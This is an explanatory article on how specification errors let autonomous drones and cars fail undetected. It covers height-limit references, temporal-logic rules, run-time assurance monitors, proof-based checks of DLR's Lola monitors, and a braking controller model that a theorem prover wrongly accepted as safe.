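# Specification errors as a source of undetected failure in autonomous vehicles and drones

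## What a specification error is and why it can go unnoticed

A specification error is a fault in the statement of what a system must do. The makers of self-driving cars and drones write these specifications at several levels, from sentences in safety documents to formulas that a computer can check. If a specification is wrong, a car or drone can meet it in full and still do something dangerous, while every test that compares the machine with the specification passes. Most testing is designed to find implementation errors, the more familiar kind of software fault, in which the code departs from its specification.

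### From intent to code

A system begins with an intent, such as keeping drones well below crewed aircraft, which is mostly unwritten. A requirement puts the intent into ordinary language, such as "The drone shall fly no higher than 120 metres." A specification restates the requirement precisely enough to build or check a system against. It defines which sensor supplies the height, what point the height is measured from, and how often the software compares the reading with the 120-metre limit. Programmers write the code from the specification. Often they also write a monitor, a component that checks the running system and raises an alarm or starts a recovery when the system breaks a stated rule.

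Mistakes can happen at each step. The author of the requirement may forget a situation or word the requirement ambiguously. Whoever turns it into a specification may misinterpret it, write a formula that means something else, or rely on a false assumption about the surroundings. The programmer may then introduce an ordinary bug. A monitor is affected by every mistake made in the steps before it and can have bugs of its own.

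Engineers use "verification" to mean checking that a system satisfies its specification, and "validation" to mean checking that the specification captures what people want. Verification covers the last step of the chain, so validation has to cover everything before it.

A test runs the system on a few chosen inputs, whereas a proof covers every input that its assumptions allow. Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019), in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, surveyed formal methods, the mathematical techniques that include such proofs, and argued that testing and simulation alone cannot ensure that an autonomous robot is correct. However, a proof shows only that code meets its specification, not that the specification is right. This problem motivates *Monitoring with Verified Guarantees* (Dauer, Finkbeiner and Schirmer, 2021). Their tools can generate a provably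 correct monitor from a formal description, but the description itself "is still prone to human errors".

### A height limit that starts from the wrong place

Suppose the requirement is that a drone stay within 120 metres of the ground. An engineer writes the specification as "height above the take-off point never exceeds 120 metres". This is convenient because the drone can set its altimeter to zero at launch and needs no map of the terrain. The code subtracts the launch altitude from the current altitude and stops the drone from climbing once the difference reaches 120 metres. Testers fly the drone over an airfield and correctly find that it stops climbing at 120 metres. A colleague gives a sound proof that no sequence of pilot commands can push the difference past 120 metres.

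Now the drone takes off from the edge of a plateau, climbs 100 metres and flies out over a valley whose floor lies 200 metres below the launch point. It is 300 metres above the ground, but the code computes 100, which is inside the limit, so no alarm sounds. The failure goes undetected because none of the checks in place can register that the drone has broken the rule people cared about. The same specification can also be too restrictive. A drone that launches from the valley and follows the hillside upward will stop 120 metres above its starting point, even if the slope is only 20 metres beneath it.

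European drone law uses both ways of measuring height. The *Annex to Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945*, published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), requires that drones of class C0, the lightest, be unable to fly more than 120 metres above the take-off point. For classes C1 to C3, manufacturers may instead fit a limiter that measures height from either the surface or the take-off point. The operating rule, however, requires the person flying to keep the drone within 120 metres of the closest point of the terrain, as EASA's *Can I fly my drone anywhere I want to?* explains. A manufacturer can therefore comply fully with these product rules and still sell a drone that can fly higher above the terrain than the operating rule allows.

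The law does not treat this as a defect, because the pilot is responsible for the difference between the two limits. The drone maker DJI lists one limit as the manufacturer's duty and the other as the operator's. DeltaQuad, another maker, warns in its manual that its maximum altitude is relative to the take-off location and that varying ground needs special care. This arrangement is a reasonable compromise if an attentive pilot is there to notice the valley, but otherwise nobody will. Koopman and Widen (2024) make the general point in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that classical safety practice often relies on a human operator to stay within operating limits, while an autonomous system has to enforce them itself.

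DJI's account also describes an implementation error. In September 2023, a bug in a firmware update temporarily removed the height limit from one of its C0 drones, the Mini 4 Pro. Any tester could have found that bug by climbing to 121 metres over a flat field, but test flights over a flat field can't reveal that height is being measured from the wrong starting point.

### Reading a formula about time

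Many specifications for vehicles concern order and timing, and engineers often write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what holds always, eventually, or until something else happens. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, give a flight rule for a NASA experimental aircraft:

□((cmd = takeoff) → ◇[0,40] (alt ≥ 600))

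The box means "always", the arrow "if … then", and the diamond "at some moment", here within the window in brackets. Read aloud: "It is always the case that, if the command is take-off, then at some moment in the next 40 seconds the altitude is at least 600 feet." Their second example uses "until":

¬dangerous_cmd until alt ≥ 200 m

"No dangerous command comes until the altitude is at least 200 metres." (Schirmer and colleagues' own English version has "more than 200 meters", while the formula admits exactly 200. It hardly matters here, but small slips between prose and symbols are easy to make.)

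A small change can stop such a rule from working. Without the bracket, the first formula requires only that the aircraft reach 600 feet at some moment, with no deadline. An aircraft that has sat on the runway for an hour has not yet violated it, because it might still climb. Schirmer and colleagues call the unbounded "eventually" rather vague because one can always extend a run so that it satisfies the property. A monitor for the shortened formula could never raise an alarm, however well its programmer coded it. Even the full formula permits an aircraft to touch 600 feet and immediately descend, and it does not define the point from which "alt" is measured.

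### Five kinds of specification error

A wrong formula is a rule that means something other than its author intended. Examples include the missing time window, an "and" in place of an "or", and a variable that holds a different quantity than the author had in mind.

A specification has a missing case when it has no rule for a situation that matters, even if every rule it does contain is correct. For example, European rules allow a drone to fly up to 15 metres above an obstacle taller than 120 metres if the obstacle's owner has requested it. A height limiter that omits this exception will block a lawful inspection of a tall mast. Missing cases are hard to catch in review because there is no faulty line for a reviewer to notice.

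Requirements can also conflict. For example, one rule might forbid a drone from exceeding 120 metres, while another requires it to climb to 150 metres before flying home if it loses its radio link. Each rule is sensible alone, but the drone cannot follow both when the link drops. Engineers call a set of requirements realisable if some system can meet all of them whatever inputs arrive, and this pair is not realisable. The code will break one of the rules, and the programmer has in effect chosen which. Verification is more likely to catch this kind of error than the others, because no code can pass a full set of checks against both rules, but the checks must include a case in which the link fails.

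A false assumption undermines an otherwise sound guarantee. An assumption is a stated condition on inputs or surroundings under which the guarantee applies. Dauer and colleagues present a simplified drone monitor whose author assumes that the drone is always inside the geofence, the virtual boundary of the permitted airspace, while landing. Under this assumption, the monitor provably never orders a parachute release and a new landing attempt at the same time. If wind carries a fast-moving drone across the boundary during its approach, while it is still more than 100 metres up, the assumption fails and the monitor orders both.

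The last kind is an assumption so strong that it rules out every case the check was meant to cover. Verification tools typically prove that an assertion, a property the author expects to hold, is true whenever the assumptions are true. Suppose an engineer assumes that the drone never rises above 100 metres and asserts that above 120 metres it always descends. The tool returns "proved", and would do so even if the descent code were deleted, because the drone in the model never gets that high. Logicians call this vacuous truth. In the extreme case, the assumptions contradict each other, so no run satisfies them and every assertion passes, including absurd ones. The take-off formula above has a milder form of this problem, since a flight log that contains no take-off command satisfies it automatically.

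These kinds of error overlap. The height limit could count as a wrong formula, because it uses the wrong variable, or as a false assumption, because it would be correct if the ground were flat. The label depends largely on whether the designer wrote down the flat-ground assumption. Writing it down is better practice, because a colleague who knows the area is hilly can then object.

### When the wrong rule sits in the monitor

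Aviation engineers have a standard design, called run-time assurance, that uses a monitor to try to catch what testing misses. ASTM International's standard F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021), describes it. Engineers use it because some functions, such as an autopilot that runs on a neural network, are too complex or too opaque for the usual evidence of airworthiness. Developers leave such a function unproven and surround it with simpler parts that they can vouch for.

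The complex function, which is the unproven part, flies the aircraft in normal conditions. A safety monitor continuously checks the behaviour of this function or of the whole aircraft. When the monitor detects misbehaviour, it triggers a switch that transfers control to a recovery function, which serves only to keep the aircraft in a safe state. There may be several recovery functions. Dauer and colleagues suggest braking during take-off, a parachute in cruise flight and a go-around (breaking off the approach to try again) during landing. An input manager checks the data that the other components use. In the "simplex" form of this design, a trusted controller takes over when an untrusted one violates a safety property. Dutle, Muñoz and Crespo, at NASA, describe it as an emerging way to bring machine learning into aircraft operations.

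Designers set limits called predefined bounds, and ASTM counts any violation of them as a failure of the run-time assurance system. Because detection, switching and recovery all take time, the monitor has to intervene before a violation occurs, so designers derive an earlier trigger threshold from the bounds. If a drone must not pass 120 metres and needs 10 metres to stop climbing, the threshold can be no higher than 110 metres.

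Designers must also look for gaps. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, requires that at every point where the complex function will operate, a monitor can detect misbehaviour and a recovery can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is absent, designers must build it or forbid flight at that point. This guards systematically against missing cases, but only along the dimensions the designer chooses to map, such as speed or sensor range. A designer who does not think to include terrain will miss the gap over the valley.

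Because the complex function is untrusted by design, the safety of the flight depends on the monitor's rule. That rule is itself a specification, and if it is wrong, the monitor can miss a failure. For example, a monitor that computes height from the take-off point will raise no alarm while the drone flies 300 metres above the valley floor. If the same misreading of the requirement produced both the monitor and the autopilot, they will share the error, and the monitor will provide no independent check against it.

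The other outcome is a needless recovery, as when the monitor takes control from a drone that is flying safely up a hillside. This can itself be dangerous. Dauer and colleagues treat a parachute release during a landing approach as a hazard, since the aircraft may have been under control until the monitor intervened. The 2017 edition of the ASTM standard also advised manufacturers to minimise false alarms because they undermine users' confidence and disrupt operations. In a forum request titled *Fence max alt in terrain frame*, a user of the ArduPilot autopilot software complains that its altitude fence measures height from the take-off point and would block lawful flights up a mountain. The user had therefore left the fence switched off, so it provided no protection.

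Tuning the threshold does not solve this, because the monitor measures the wrong quantity. A limit of 60 metres above take-off would still let the drone fly 260 metres above the valley floor, and it would stop even more flights on the hillside. If the monitor measured the right quantity, a tighter threshold would reduce missed failures but cause more needless recoveries, and designers could look for a sensible balance.

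### The car industry's term for it

The older automotive standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, which it defines as departures from what the designers intended. Koopman and Widen observe that this approach implicitly assumes a system is safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. A second standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers what that approach leaves out. It deals with unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which are either limits on what the technology can do or insufficiencies of specification.

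Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, quote the definition of an insufficiency of specification as a "specification, possibly incomplete, contributing to either a hazardous behavior" or to a failure to deal with foreseeable indirect misuse, "when activated by one or more triggering conditions". A triggering condition is a specific circumstance that sets off the system's harmful reaction. In their example, a car is driving behind a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. The specification is insufficient if the designers specified an evasive manoeuvre that is inadequate when the ice comes off, whereas sensors that cannot properly observe the truck's load are a limit of the technology. One of the plainer examples in ISO's 2021 draft of the standard is a car that cannot handle uncommon road signs because its specification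 has gaps.

The definition is narrower than "specification error" as used here because it requires a link to hazardous behaviour (or misuse), so a rule that only grounds a drone unnecessarily might not qualify. But the idea of a triggering condition explains well why such errors stay hidden. The take-off height limit, for example, is wrong from the start, but the error has no effect until someone flies over a valley.

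ISO 21448 has weaknesses. Putze and colleagues found that neither it nor ISO 26262 defines "hazardous behavior", and that the obvious way to define the term would make the definitions circular. They propose a fix. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 offers general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for finding specification insufficiencies, which can arise just because developers do not know what behaviour an environment demands. Koopman and Widen add that, although the standard emphasizes repeated trial and analysis, it assumes developers can make a specification complete enough before the vehicle goes on the road.

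## Errors found by proof in the monitors of an unmanned aircraft

Engineers can look for errors in a specification by writing down properties it should have and getting a computer to try to prove them. Dauer and colleagues did this for ten monitor specifications at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), which flies a fleet of unmanned research aircraft. The specifications came from a 2016 master's thesis by Sebastian Schirmer, one of the three researchers, and drew on interviews with DLR engineers. Their authors had run them against log files and in simulation, and considered them correct. The attempted proofs exposed six errors in four of the specifications, and in a fifth they exposed a possible tie between two sensors that nobody had provided for.

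The study is small but useful, because the specifications had already passed their tests before the proofs began. Any error the proofs found was therefore one that the tests had missed.

### How a Lola monitor works

The specifications are written in Lola, a language for describing monitors. *Stream Runtime Monitoring on UAS* (Adolf, Faymonville and colleagues, 2018) reports that Saarland University and DLR spent about a year adapting Lola to DLR's ARTIS aircraft, which include an 85-kilogram machine with two rotors. The teams had to add decimal arithmetic and trigonometry to the language. They found writing the specifications "extremely difficult and expensive", but worthwhile.

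A Lola monitor works on streams, which are sequences of values that grow by one entry at each time step. Input streams carry sensor readings, and output streams hold values that the monitor computes from other streams. A trigger is a condition that sends a message whenever it is true. A monitor for the 120-metre height limit might look like this:

```
input height
output too_high := height > 120
output count := if too_high then count[-1, 0] + 1 else 0
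trigger count > 10 "Descend"
```

The expression `count[-1, 0]` is an offset that fetches the value `count` had one step earlier. The 0 is a default, which the monitor uses at the first reading, when there is no earlier value. If the heights are 118, 121, 122 and 119, `count` takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 0. The trigger fires only after more than ten high readings in a row, so one noisy reading does not set it off. Offsets can also point forward, in which case the monitor waits for the later value.

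A Lola specification defines what to compute, and a compiler works out the order of the calculations and the memory they need. Existing tools could already prove that the resulting program matched the specification, but the specification itself had no proof of correctness.

### Assumptions, assertions and induction

Dauer and colleagues added two statements to the language, `assume` and `assert`, for writing assumptions and assertions in the specification itself. A label links each assertion to the assumptions it may rely on.

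The tool passes all this to Z3, an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical conditions. Z3 looks for sensor readings that meet the assumptions but break the assertion. If it finds some, it returns them as a counterexample, a concrete run that the engineer can step through. If it shows that none exist, it has proved the assertion.

The tool uses induction because a flight can last any number of steps. For example, one assertion in the fuel monitor is that the fuel at the start of the flight, `start_fuel`, is never less than the current fuel. At the first step, `start_fuel` takes its default value, which is the current reading, so the two are equal. For any later step, the solver assumes that the assertion held one step before. Since then `start_fuel` has not changed, and the author has assumed that fuel only falls, so the assertion still holds. These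 two checks cover a flight of any length. Specifications that refer to values several steps back or ahead need more cases, because default values are used near the beginning and end of the stream. The tool unfolds enough steps at both ends to cover every combination. Every check on the DLR specifications finished within seconds.

The method is sound, meaning that if the tool accepts a specification, no run that meets the assumptions can break the assertions. However, it can reject a correct specification. Dauer and colleagues give an example with a stream called `sum`. If the previous sum was at most 10, the new sum is 0; otherwise the monitor adds an input `a` to the previous sum. The assumption is that `a` is at most 10, and the assertion is that `sum` is at most 100. The sum starts at 0 and stays there. But the induction step may start from any previous value that the assertion allows,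 so the solver can pick 95, add 10 and report a violation at 105, although no real run reaches 95.

The author can rule out some impossible counterexamples by adding assertions. Asserting that `sum` is at most 10, for example, makes the proof succeed, because every previous value this allows leads to 0. Finding such assertions takes skill, and Dauer and colleagues leave automating the search to later work. The solver also treats any mathematical function it does not support as able to return any value in its range, which produces more impossible counterexamples. Somebody therefore has to check whether the aircraft could really produce each counterexample.

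### What the ten specifications contained

| Specification | What it monitors | Outputs | Assumptions | Assertions | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gps_vel_output | Speed, heading and update rate from the satellite receiver | 14 | 6 | 6 | None |
| gps_pos_output | Position and height | 19 | 3 | 10 | None |
| imu_output | Accelerations, including frozen sensors | 18 | 6 | 6 | Wrong default value; division by zero |
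| nav_output | Jumps in position | 25 | 3 | 5 | Missing absolute value |
| tagging | Periods of near-zero speed | 6 | 2 | 2 | None |
| ctrl_output | Fuel, battery and flight phases | 25 | 7 | 8 | Wrong threshold comparisons |
| mm_output_1 | Permitted changes of flight state | 4 | 1 | 2 | None |
| mm_output_2 | Time spent hovering and landing | 17 | 6 | 9 | Missing "if" condition; wrong default value |
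| contingency_output | Choice between a laser and an optical sensor | 4 | 8 | 1 | Observation: both sensors trusted at a tie |
| health_output | Distance to obstacles, given the speed | 1 | 5 | 1 | None |

In total, there are 50 assertions for 133 output streams. Dauer and colleagues sort the findings into classical bugs, misuse of Lola's operators, and wrong interpretations, where the specification differs from what its designer intended.

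A "classical bug" in a Lola specification counts as a specification error because a verified compiler takes the Lola text as correct. It could also be called a programming error. A Lola specification is detailed enough to run, so there is little difference between specifying and programming here, and any programmer might make some of these mistakes.

### A fuel alarm that works backwards

The fuel monitor in ctrl_output should send a message when the tank falls below half, another below 25% and a third below 10%. It compares a stream called `fuel_level` with 0.50, 0.25 and 0.10. The original specification defined that stream as

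`fuel_level := (start_fuel - fuel) / start_fuel`

which is the share of fuel that the aircraft has used, when the thresholds call for the share it has left. Suppose the tank holds 100 units at the start. With 95 units left the formula gives (100 − 95)/100 = 0.05. That is below all three thresholds, so every alarm condition holds with the tank almost full. With 5 units left it gives 0.95, and none of them holds. The correction subtracts the old result from 1.

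| Fuel left | Faulty level | Alarm conditions that hold | Corrected level | Alarm conditions that hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.00 | half, warning, danger | 1.00 | none |
| 95 | 0.05 | half, warning, danger | 0.95 | none |
| 60 | 0.40 | half | 0.60 | none |
| 20 | 0.80 | none | 0.20 | half, warning |
| 5 | 0.95 | none | 0.05 | half, warning, danger |

The type of trigger used for the messages makes the error worse because, as Adolf and colleagues define it, it prints its text only the first time the condition holds. With the faulty formula, all three messages appear at the first reading, when the tank is full, and the operator gets no more fuel messages during the flight.

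None of the assertions specifies what the level should be at 95 units or at 5. The one that failed requires an alarm condition, once true, to stay true, which makes sense if fuel can only fall. Two readings are enough to violate it. At 100 units the level is 0, so the danger condition holds, but at 85 units the level is 0.15 and the condition no longer holds. The proof therefore caught the error indirectly, through a property that a backwards gauge happens to violate. If the author had typed 0.05 instead of 0.50 for the half-tank threshold, the assertion would have passed.

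Dauer and colleagues do not explain how the error got through testing. Three fuel messages in the first instant of a log should look odd to anyone who reads it. Perhaps nobody had a log in which the tank ran low, or the testers were looking at other parts of the output. The same file monitors battery power with the same formula, the share consumed, but correctly triggers those alarms when the value rises *above* 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90. The error may have arisen when somebody copied the formula from one monitor to the other without reversing the comparisons.

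### A false freeze and a tie

A sensor that keeps returning exactly the same number has probably failed. The specification imu_output therefore compares the current acceleration with the five readings before it and raises an alarm if all six are equal. At the first reading the five earlier ones do not exist, so the monitor replaces each with a default value, which the author had set to 0.0. If the first reading is also 0.0, all six values match and the monitor reports a frozen sensor after a single measurement.

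The assertion was that the alarm stays off if each reading differs from the one before. The solver found one counterexample, which nobody had anticipated. The repair changes the default for the oldest position to 0.1 so that the defaults no longer match. Dauer and colleagues call the situation unlikely but worth excluding, because an emergency procedure that starts for no reason could hurt people on the ground.

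That assertion requires the monitor not to raise an alarm when the readings change, but no assertion in the file requires an alarm when they stop changing. A monitor that never reported a frozen sensor would satisfy that assertion.

The tie occurs in contingency_output, which computes how much to trust a laser sensor and an optical sensor that observe the same obstacles. Each sensor's rating is 0.2 times the number of unchanged measurements, plus 0.4 times the number of measurements, plus 0.4 times the average distance to the obstacle. The trust in the laser is its rating divided by the sum of both ratings, and the trust in the optical sensor is the remainder. The monitor signals trust in a sensor if the trust in it is at least 0.5.

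If the laser reports 5 unchanged measurements, 20 measurements and a distance of 10, its rating is 1 + 8 + 4 = 13. If the optical sensor reports 5, 10 and 20 for the same quantities, its rating is 1 + 4 + 8 = 13. Both sensors then get exactly 0.5 and both signals come on, although the optical sensor puts the obstacle twice as far away. This would hardly matter for a message on a screen, but if the monitor acts as the switch in a run-time assurance design and has to pass on one sensor's readings, the specification does not determine which. Whether this is an error depends on the use, which is presumably why the table lists it as an observation.

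The usual remedy is to give one sensor priority. In the published version, the laser's signal comes on when its trust value is at least 0.5 and the optical sensor's when its trust value is more than 0.5, so the two signals can no longer come on together. This specification is correct, but the published assertion is wrong because it still requires the two trust values to differ, and they can be equal. An assertion that the two signals are never on together would have expressed the intent.

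### Would the failures have gone undetected?

Dauer and colleagues infer that the errors "would have resulted in undetected failures". They report no flight that went wrong because of one of these monitors, and no simulation in which a monitor missed a real fault. A low tank would be an undetected failure of the whole aircraft only if the pilot on the ground and any other fuel gauge also missed it.

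The errors also differ in their effects. The backwards fuel formula first raises false alarms, then hides a real danger. The missing absolute value in nav_output also hides a real danger. That monitor uses speed and elapsed time to calculate how far the aircraft should have moved, compares this with the distance between two GPS positions, and is meant to report a jump if they differ by more than a metre. An aircraft at 20 metres per second should cover 2 metres in a tenth of a second. If the GPS position sticks, the difference is 0 − 2 = −2, which is not greater than 1, so without the absolute value the monitor raises no alarm.

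The frozen-sensor default causes a false alarm, and the missing condition in mm_output_2 probably does too. The corrected file resets a timer when the aircraft begins to land and flags an error if the landing takes more than 20 seconds. Without the reset, a long hover just before the landing would count towards the 20 seconds, and the error would appear at once. The division by zero in imu_output is most likely in the update rate, which the monitor calculates by dividing by the gap between two time stamps. If the two stamps are the same, the result is undefined or infinite, and an infinite value stays in the running average for the rest of the flight.

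The sentence can be read more generously, to mean that in each case the monitor itself would have failed and nothing was in place to flag that. This is true of all six errors, but it is a weaker claim than saying that six kinds of aircraft failure would have gone unnoticed.

The ten specifications in the table come from one project, and the people who checked them were building the tool and included the person who wrote the originals. The table therefore does not show that half of all monitor specifications contain errors. Dauer and colleagues acknowledge that manual review could also have found the errors, but call such reviews tedious and error-prone, especially where timing is involved. They did not try it, so the study does not show whether a few days of careful reading, or a test flight log in which the tank ran down, would have worked as well. It does show that a solver, once somebody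 had written the assertions, found errors in seconds that had been missed by tests the authors considered satisfactory.

### What no assertion touched

"None" in the table means only that no assertion failed. The published specifications contain lines that look wrong but that no assertion covers.

One apparent error is in gps_vel_output, one of the five files with no finding. A trigger there checks the age of the receiver's position solution, with the condition `sol_age <= 0.5` and the message "Sol age should remain zero!" The message appears when the solution is fresh and stops when it goes stale, so the comparison seems to be reversed. In imu_output, an alarm for violent movement goes off when an acceleration exceeds 15, but the condition omits the absolute value, so a reading of −20 does not set it off. The same file takes absolute values a few lines earlier, when it records the maxima.

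The jump detector calculates the distance between two GPS positions with a standard formula that ends in an arctangent, but the published text swaps the arctangent's two arguments. For an aircraft that has not moved, the result is half the circumference of the Earth, about 20,000 kilometres, so the monitor would report a jump at every reading after the first. Anyone who looked at a log file would almost certainly have noticed this, so the swap may be a slip in the printed version only, and the same could be true of the error in the solution-age trigger. Either way, the assertions do not reveal the swap. The only one about jumps requires the two distances to differ whenever the monitor reports a jump, and here they do differ. That assertion would also hold with the absolute value missing, so that error must have been found through an assertion that is not in the final file, or while somebody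 was writing one.

The assumptions can also be too strong. Seven of the files receive the time as whole seconds plus microseconds. In three of those seven, as printed, an assumption holds the seconds equal to their previous value at every step, starting from a default of 0, so they stay at 0. A real clock violates this within a second, and from then on the proofs that rely on it guarantee nothing. The cause may be an "and" written in place of an "or". The effect is probably slight, since some assertions, such as those about fuel, do not depend on the clock, but nothing in the assumption would make the solver report an error.

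No assertion of this kind can show whether a specification checks what the operator wanted. The specification gps_pos_output raises an alarm when the aircraft has climbed more than 100 metres above its height at the first reading. It has ten assertions, more than any other specification, and Dauer and colleagues report no error in it. But like the take-off height limit, it measures height from the starting point, and the operator may have wanted a different reference.

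### Division errors in a compiler's proof

A year earlier, part of the same research group had found specification errors while trying to prove something else. In *Verified Rust Monitors for Lola Specifications*, Finkbeiner, Oswald and colleagues (2020) describe a compiler they built to turn a Lola specification into a Rust program. The compiler adds annotations that the Viper toolkit can use to prove that the program follows the specification, finishes every computation and has no memory faults. Lola defines its outputs over the entire history of the flight, but the program keeps only the last few values. The compiler therefore adds a "ghost memory" that stores every value and is used only in the proof. Engineers can delete it afterwards without changing what the monitor does.

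Finkbeiner and colleagues tried three specifications. For a simple altitude monitor, each of 20 proof runs took under ten minutes. A network traffic monitor typically took about 15 minutes, and nearly 90 in the slowest run. The third specification detects the flight phases of a drone and closely resembles part of ctrl_output. Viper could not complete its proof because the original specification divided by an input stream and nothing ruled out an input of zero. Finkbeiner and colleagues trace this to the engineers' unwritten assumptions about the aircraft, including that the value would never be zero. If it were zero in flight, the monitor could fail.

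Viper checks for division by zero without the author having to write an assertion, because division by zero is a fault in any program. Since the check does not depend on what the program is for, it finds only errors that leave a calculation undefined. If the tank is not empty at the start, the backwards fuel formula gives a defined result at every step, and the compiler would have produced a verified monitor that computes it.

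Proof attempts also gave inconsistent results. After Finkbeiner and colleagues rewrote the specification without division, four runs succeeded, two had not finished after three hours, and four either crashed or reported that some property might not hold. A failed attempt may therefore be due to an error in the specification or just to an unlucky path through the solver's search.

### Freezing the specification at Volocopter

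The ten DLR specifications concern research aircraft, whereas *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) reports on three years of work with Volocopter, a German maker of electric multi-rotor aircraft. Volocopter aims for the safety of airliners, which is one failure in a billion flight hours. The monitors use RTLola, a later version of Lola in which streams can run at different rates and the author can state time limits in seconds. One rule requires a remote-control system to switch to its backup controller within 200 milliseconds if the connection to the main controller drops.

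Engineers test each monitor in up to four stages. They first run it on log files, some of which satisfy the specification and some of which violate it. Then they connect it to a simulated aircraft, then to the real flight hardware on the ground, and finally they fly it. The aircraft in this case was the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can lift 200 kilograms. Every monitor went through at least two stages, but not all of them were flown.

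The data arrive in a different form at each stage, at first as a table in a file and in flight over a network link. Baumeister and colleagues found that each stage therefore needs its own integration of the monitor, but the specification can stay the same. Their main lesson is to keep the specification apart from the code that connects it to its surroundings. A separate layer translates incoming data into the monitor's inputs and, before the run starts, checks that it can supply every input the specification names. This check guards against a missing signal, but it would not detect a height measured from the wrong reference point.

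Baumeister and colleagues insist that the specification stay unchanged after the log-file stage, because otherwise the evidence for its correctness no longer applies. This is a sensible rule against careless edits, but it relies heavily on log-file tests, which were among the checks that the ten DLR specifications had already passed. The researchers also observe that most timing behaviour becomes visible only in the simulation stage, when the specification is supposed to be final. An engineer who finds a timing error there has to change the specification and start again, which is right but which a team under pressure will want to avoid. The report describes how the researchers refined requirements during log analysis but does not count the errors they found, so it cannot show how often this happened or whether any error survived to a later stage.

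### Writing and checking monitors in Schirmer's thesis

*Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (Schirmer, 2025), a doctoral thesis defended in February 2026, brings together much of this work. It repeats the study of the ten specifications, with full proofs that the induction method is sound, and names the tool SpecVerifier. It also addresses what to do when an assumption fails in flight, which the 2021 study had left open.

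Schirmer's monitor checks the assumptions as it runs. As long as an assumption holds, the proof guarantees the assertions that depend on it, and the monitor need not compute them. When a reading breaks the assumption, the monitor reports this and evaluates the assertions directly for as many steps as that reading can affect them. In one example, the assumption is that a velocity stays between −20 and 20, and the assertion is that the average of the last three readings does too. A reading of 26 after 10 and 12 breaks the assumption, but the average is 16, so the assertion still holds. The monitor evaluates the assertion for three steps and then goes back to checking only the assumption.

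Schirmer timed the new version on logs of ten million entries against a monitor that checks everything at every step. When no assumption failed, it was between 8% and 64% faster, with the largest gains where the assertions took the most computation. When every reading broke its assumption, it was 19% to 34% slower. Since assumptions should hold most of the time, the trade-off looks worthwhile. In the fuel monitor, the new version would report whenever a reading fails to fall, as when fuel sloshes in the tank. It cannot check an assumption that nobody wrote down, which was the problem with the divisions by zero.

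Other parts of the thesis deal with getting the specification right to begin with. The program FencyCreator generates geofence specifications from map files, so engineers do not have to type the boundaries by hand. In simulations of three aircraft types, a geofence monitor triggered flight termination, and the results helped engineers choose how early it should do so. This counts as validation because people want the aircraft to come down inside the permitted area.

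Schirmer also describes two methods for explaining why a flight violated its specification. The first is for tasks with several steps, such as landing on a ship's deck. It cuts the log into segments and matches each to the part of the specification it fits best, which lets an engineer see which step failed. The second computes the smallest change to the log that would have satisfied the specification. The thesis presents both as aids to improving the aircraft, but an engineer could also use them to check the specification. If everyone considered a flight good, and the smallest change that would satisfy the specification is a manoeuvre no pilot would want, the error is more likely to be in the rule than in the flight.

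Schirmer says industry has been slow to adopt such monitoring, possibly because the tools are immature and hard to qualify for use in aviation. The assertion checks cover only Lola, in which all streams advance in step, and this limitation matters for Volocopter. Schirmer lists extending the checks to RTLola, which has real-time rules, as future work.

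## Driving controllers proved safe under wrong assumptions

A failed proof exposed the errors in the study of DLR's monitors, but a proof can also succeed and leave an error hidden. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Krook and colleagues, 2022) presents two models of a car with a faulty braking controller, both of which a theorem prover accepted as safe. The researchers work at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg and at Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software. The prover worked correctly, but the assumptions in each model excluded the situations in which the controller would have failed.

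### A braking model as a loop

The feature in the example drives a car within its lane and must stop it before any stationary obstacle in its path. The model repeats four steps:

1. The environment places the obstacle. It may choose any position that leaves the car enough room to brake.
2. The nominal controller, which does the everyday driving, requests an acceleration. The model treats it as a black box whose requests stay within fixed limits.
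3. The safety controller checks the request. If the check fails, it orders hard braking instead.
4. The car moves with the resulting acceleration for at most one time step. It cannot roll backwards.

The car must never pass the obstacle. The safety controller can overrule any request, so Selvaraj and colleagues only need to prove that its decisions are right.

They wrote the model in differential dynamic logic, a language for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion, and used KeYmaera X, a prover for that language. An assumption enters such a model as a test. The obstacle can take any position, but if the position fails the test, the run is discarded. A theorem about "all runs" therefore covers only the runs that pass every test. Some tests are unavoidable. No controller can stop a fast car for an obstacle that appears a metre ahead, so safety can't be proved without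 an assumption that rules this out.

The loop can repeat any number of times, so the prover uses induction, as the DLR tool did for flights of any length. The user supplies a loop invariant, a statement that should be true before and after every round. The prover must show that the invariant is true at the start, that if it is true before a round it is also true after it, and that it implies the requirement. Often several invariants meet these three conditions, and the prover accepts any of them. Selvaraj and colleagues began with the simplest candidate, that the car has not passed the obstacle.

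### The exploiting controller

The safety controller in their first model lets a request through if

distance to obstacle ≥ v·T + A·T²/2

where v is the car's speed, T the length of a time step and A the highest acceleration the nominal controller may request. The right-hand side is the farthest the car can travel in one step. The designer has forgotten that the car will still be moving when the step ends.

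Suppose the car is standing still 1 metre from the obstacle. The time step is 1 second, the maximum acceleration A is 2 m/s², and the car is assumed to brake at 3 m/s². The nominal controller requests 1.8 m/s². The farthest the car could travel in one step is 2·1²/2 = 1 metre, exactly the distance available, so the check passes. One second later the car has covered 0.9 metres and is moving at 1.8 m/s. It has 0.1 metres left and needs 1.8²/(2·3) = 0.54 metres to stop.

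A real car would hit the obstacle, because stopping in 0.1 metres would require braking at 16.2 m/s², about 1.7 times the acceleration of gravity. The safety controller has stronger brakes than the 3 m/s² in the assumption, but the model includes no figure for them.

In the model, however, the environment places the obstacle again at the start of the next round and must leave the car at least 0.54 metres. The obstacle's old position leaves only 0.1 metres, so the logic discards every run in which the obstacle stays there.

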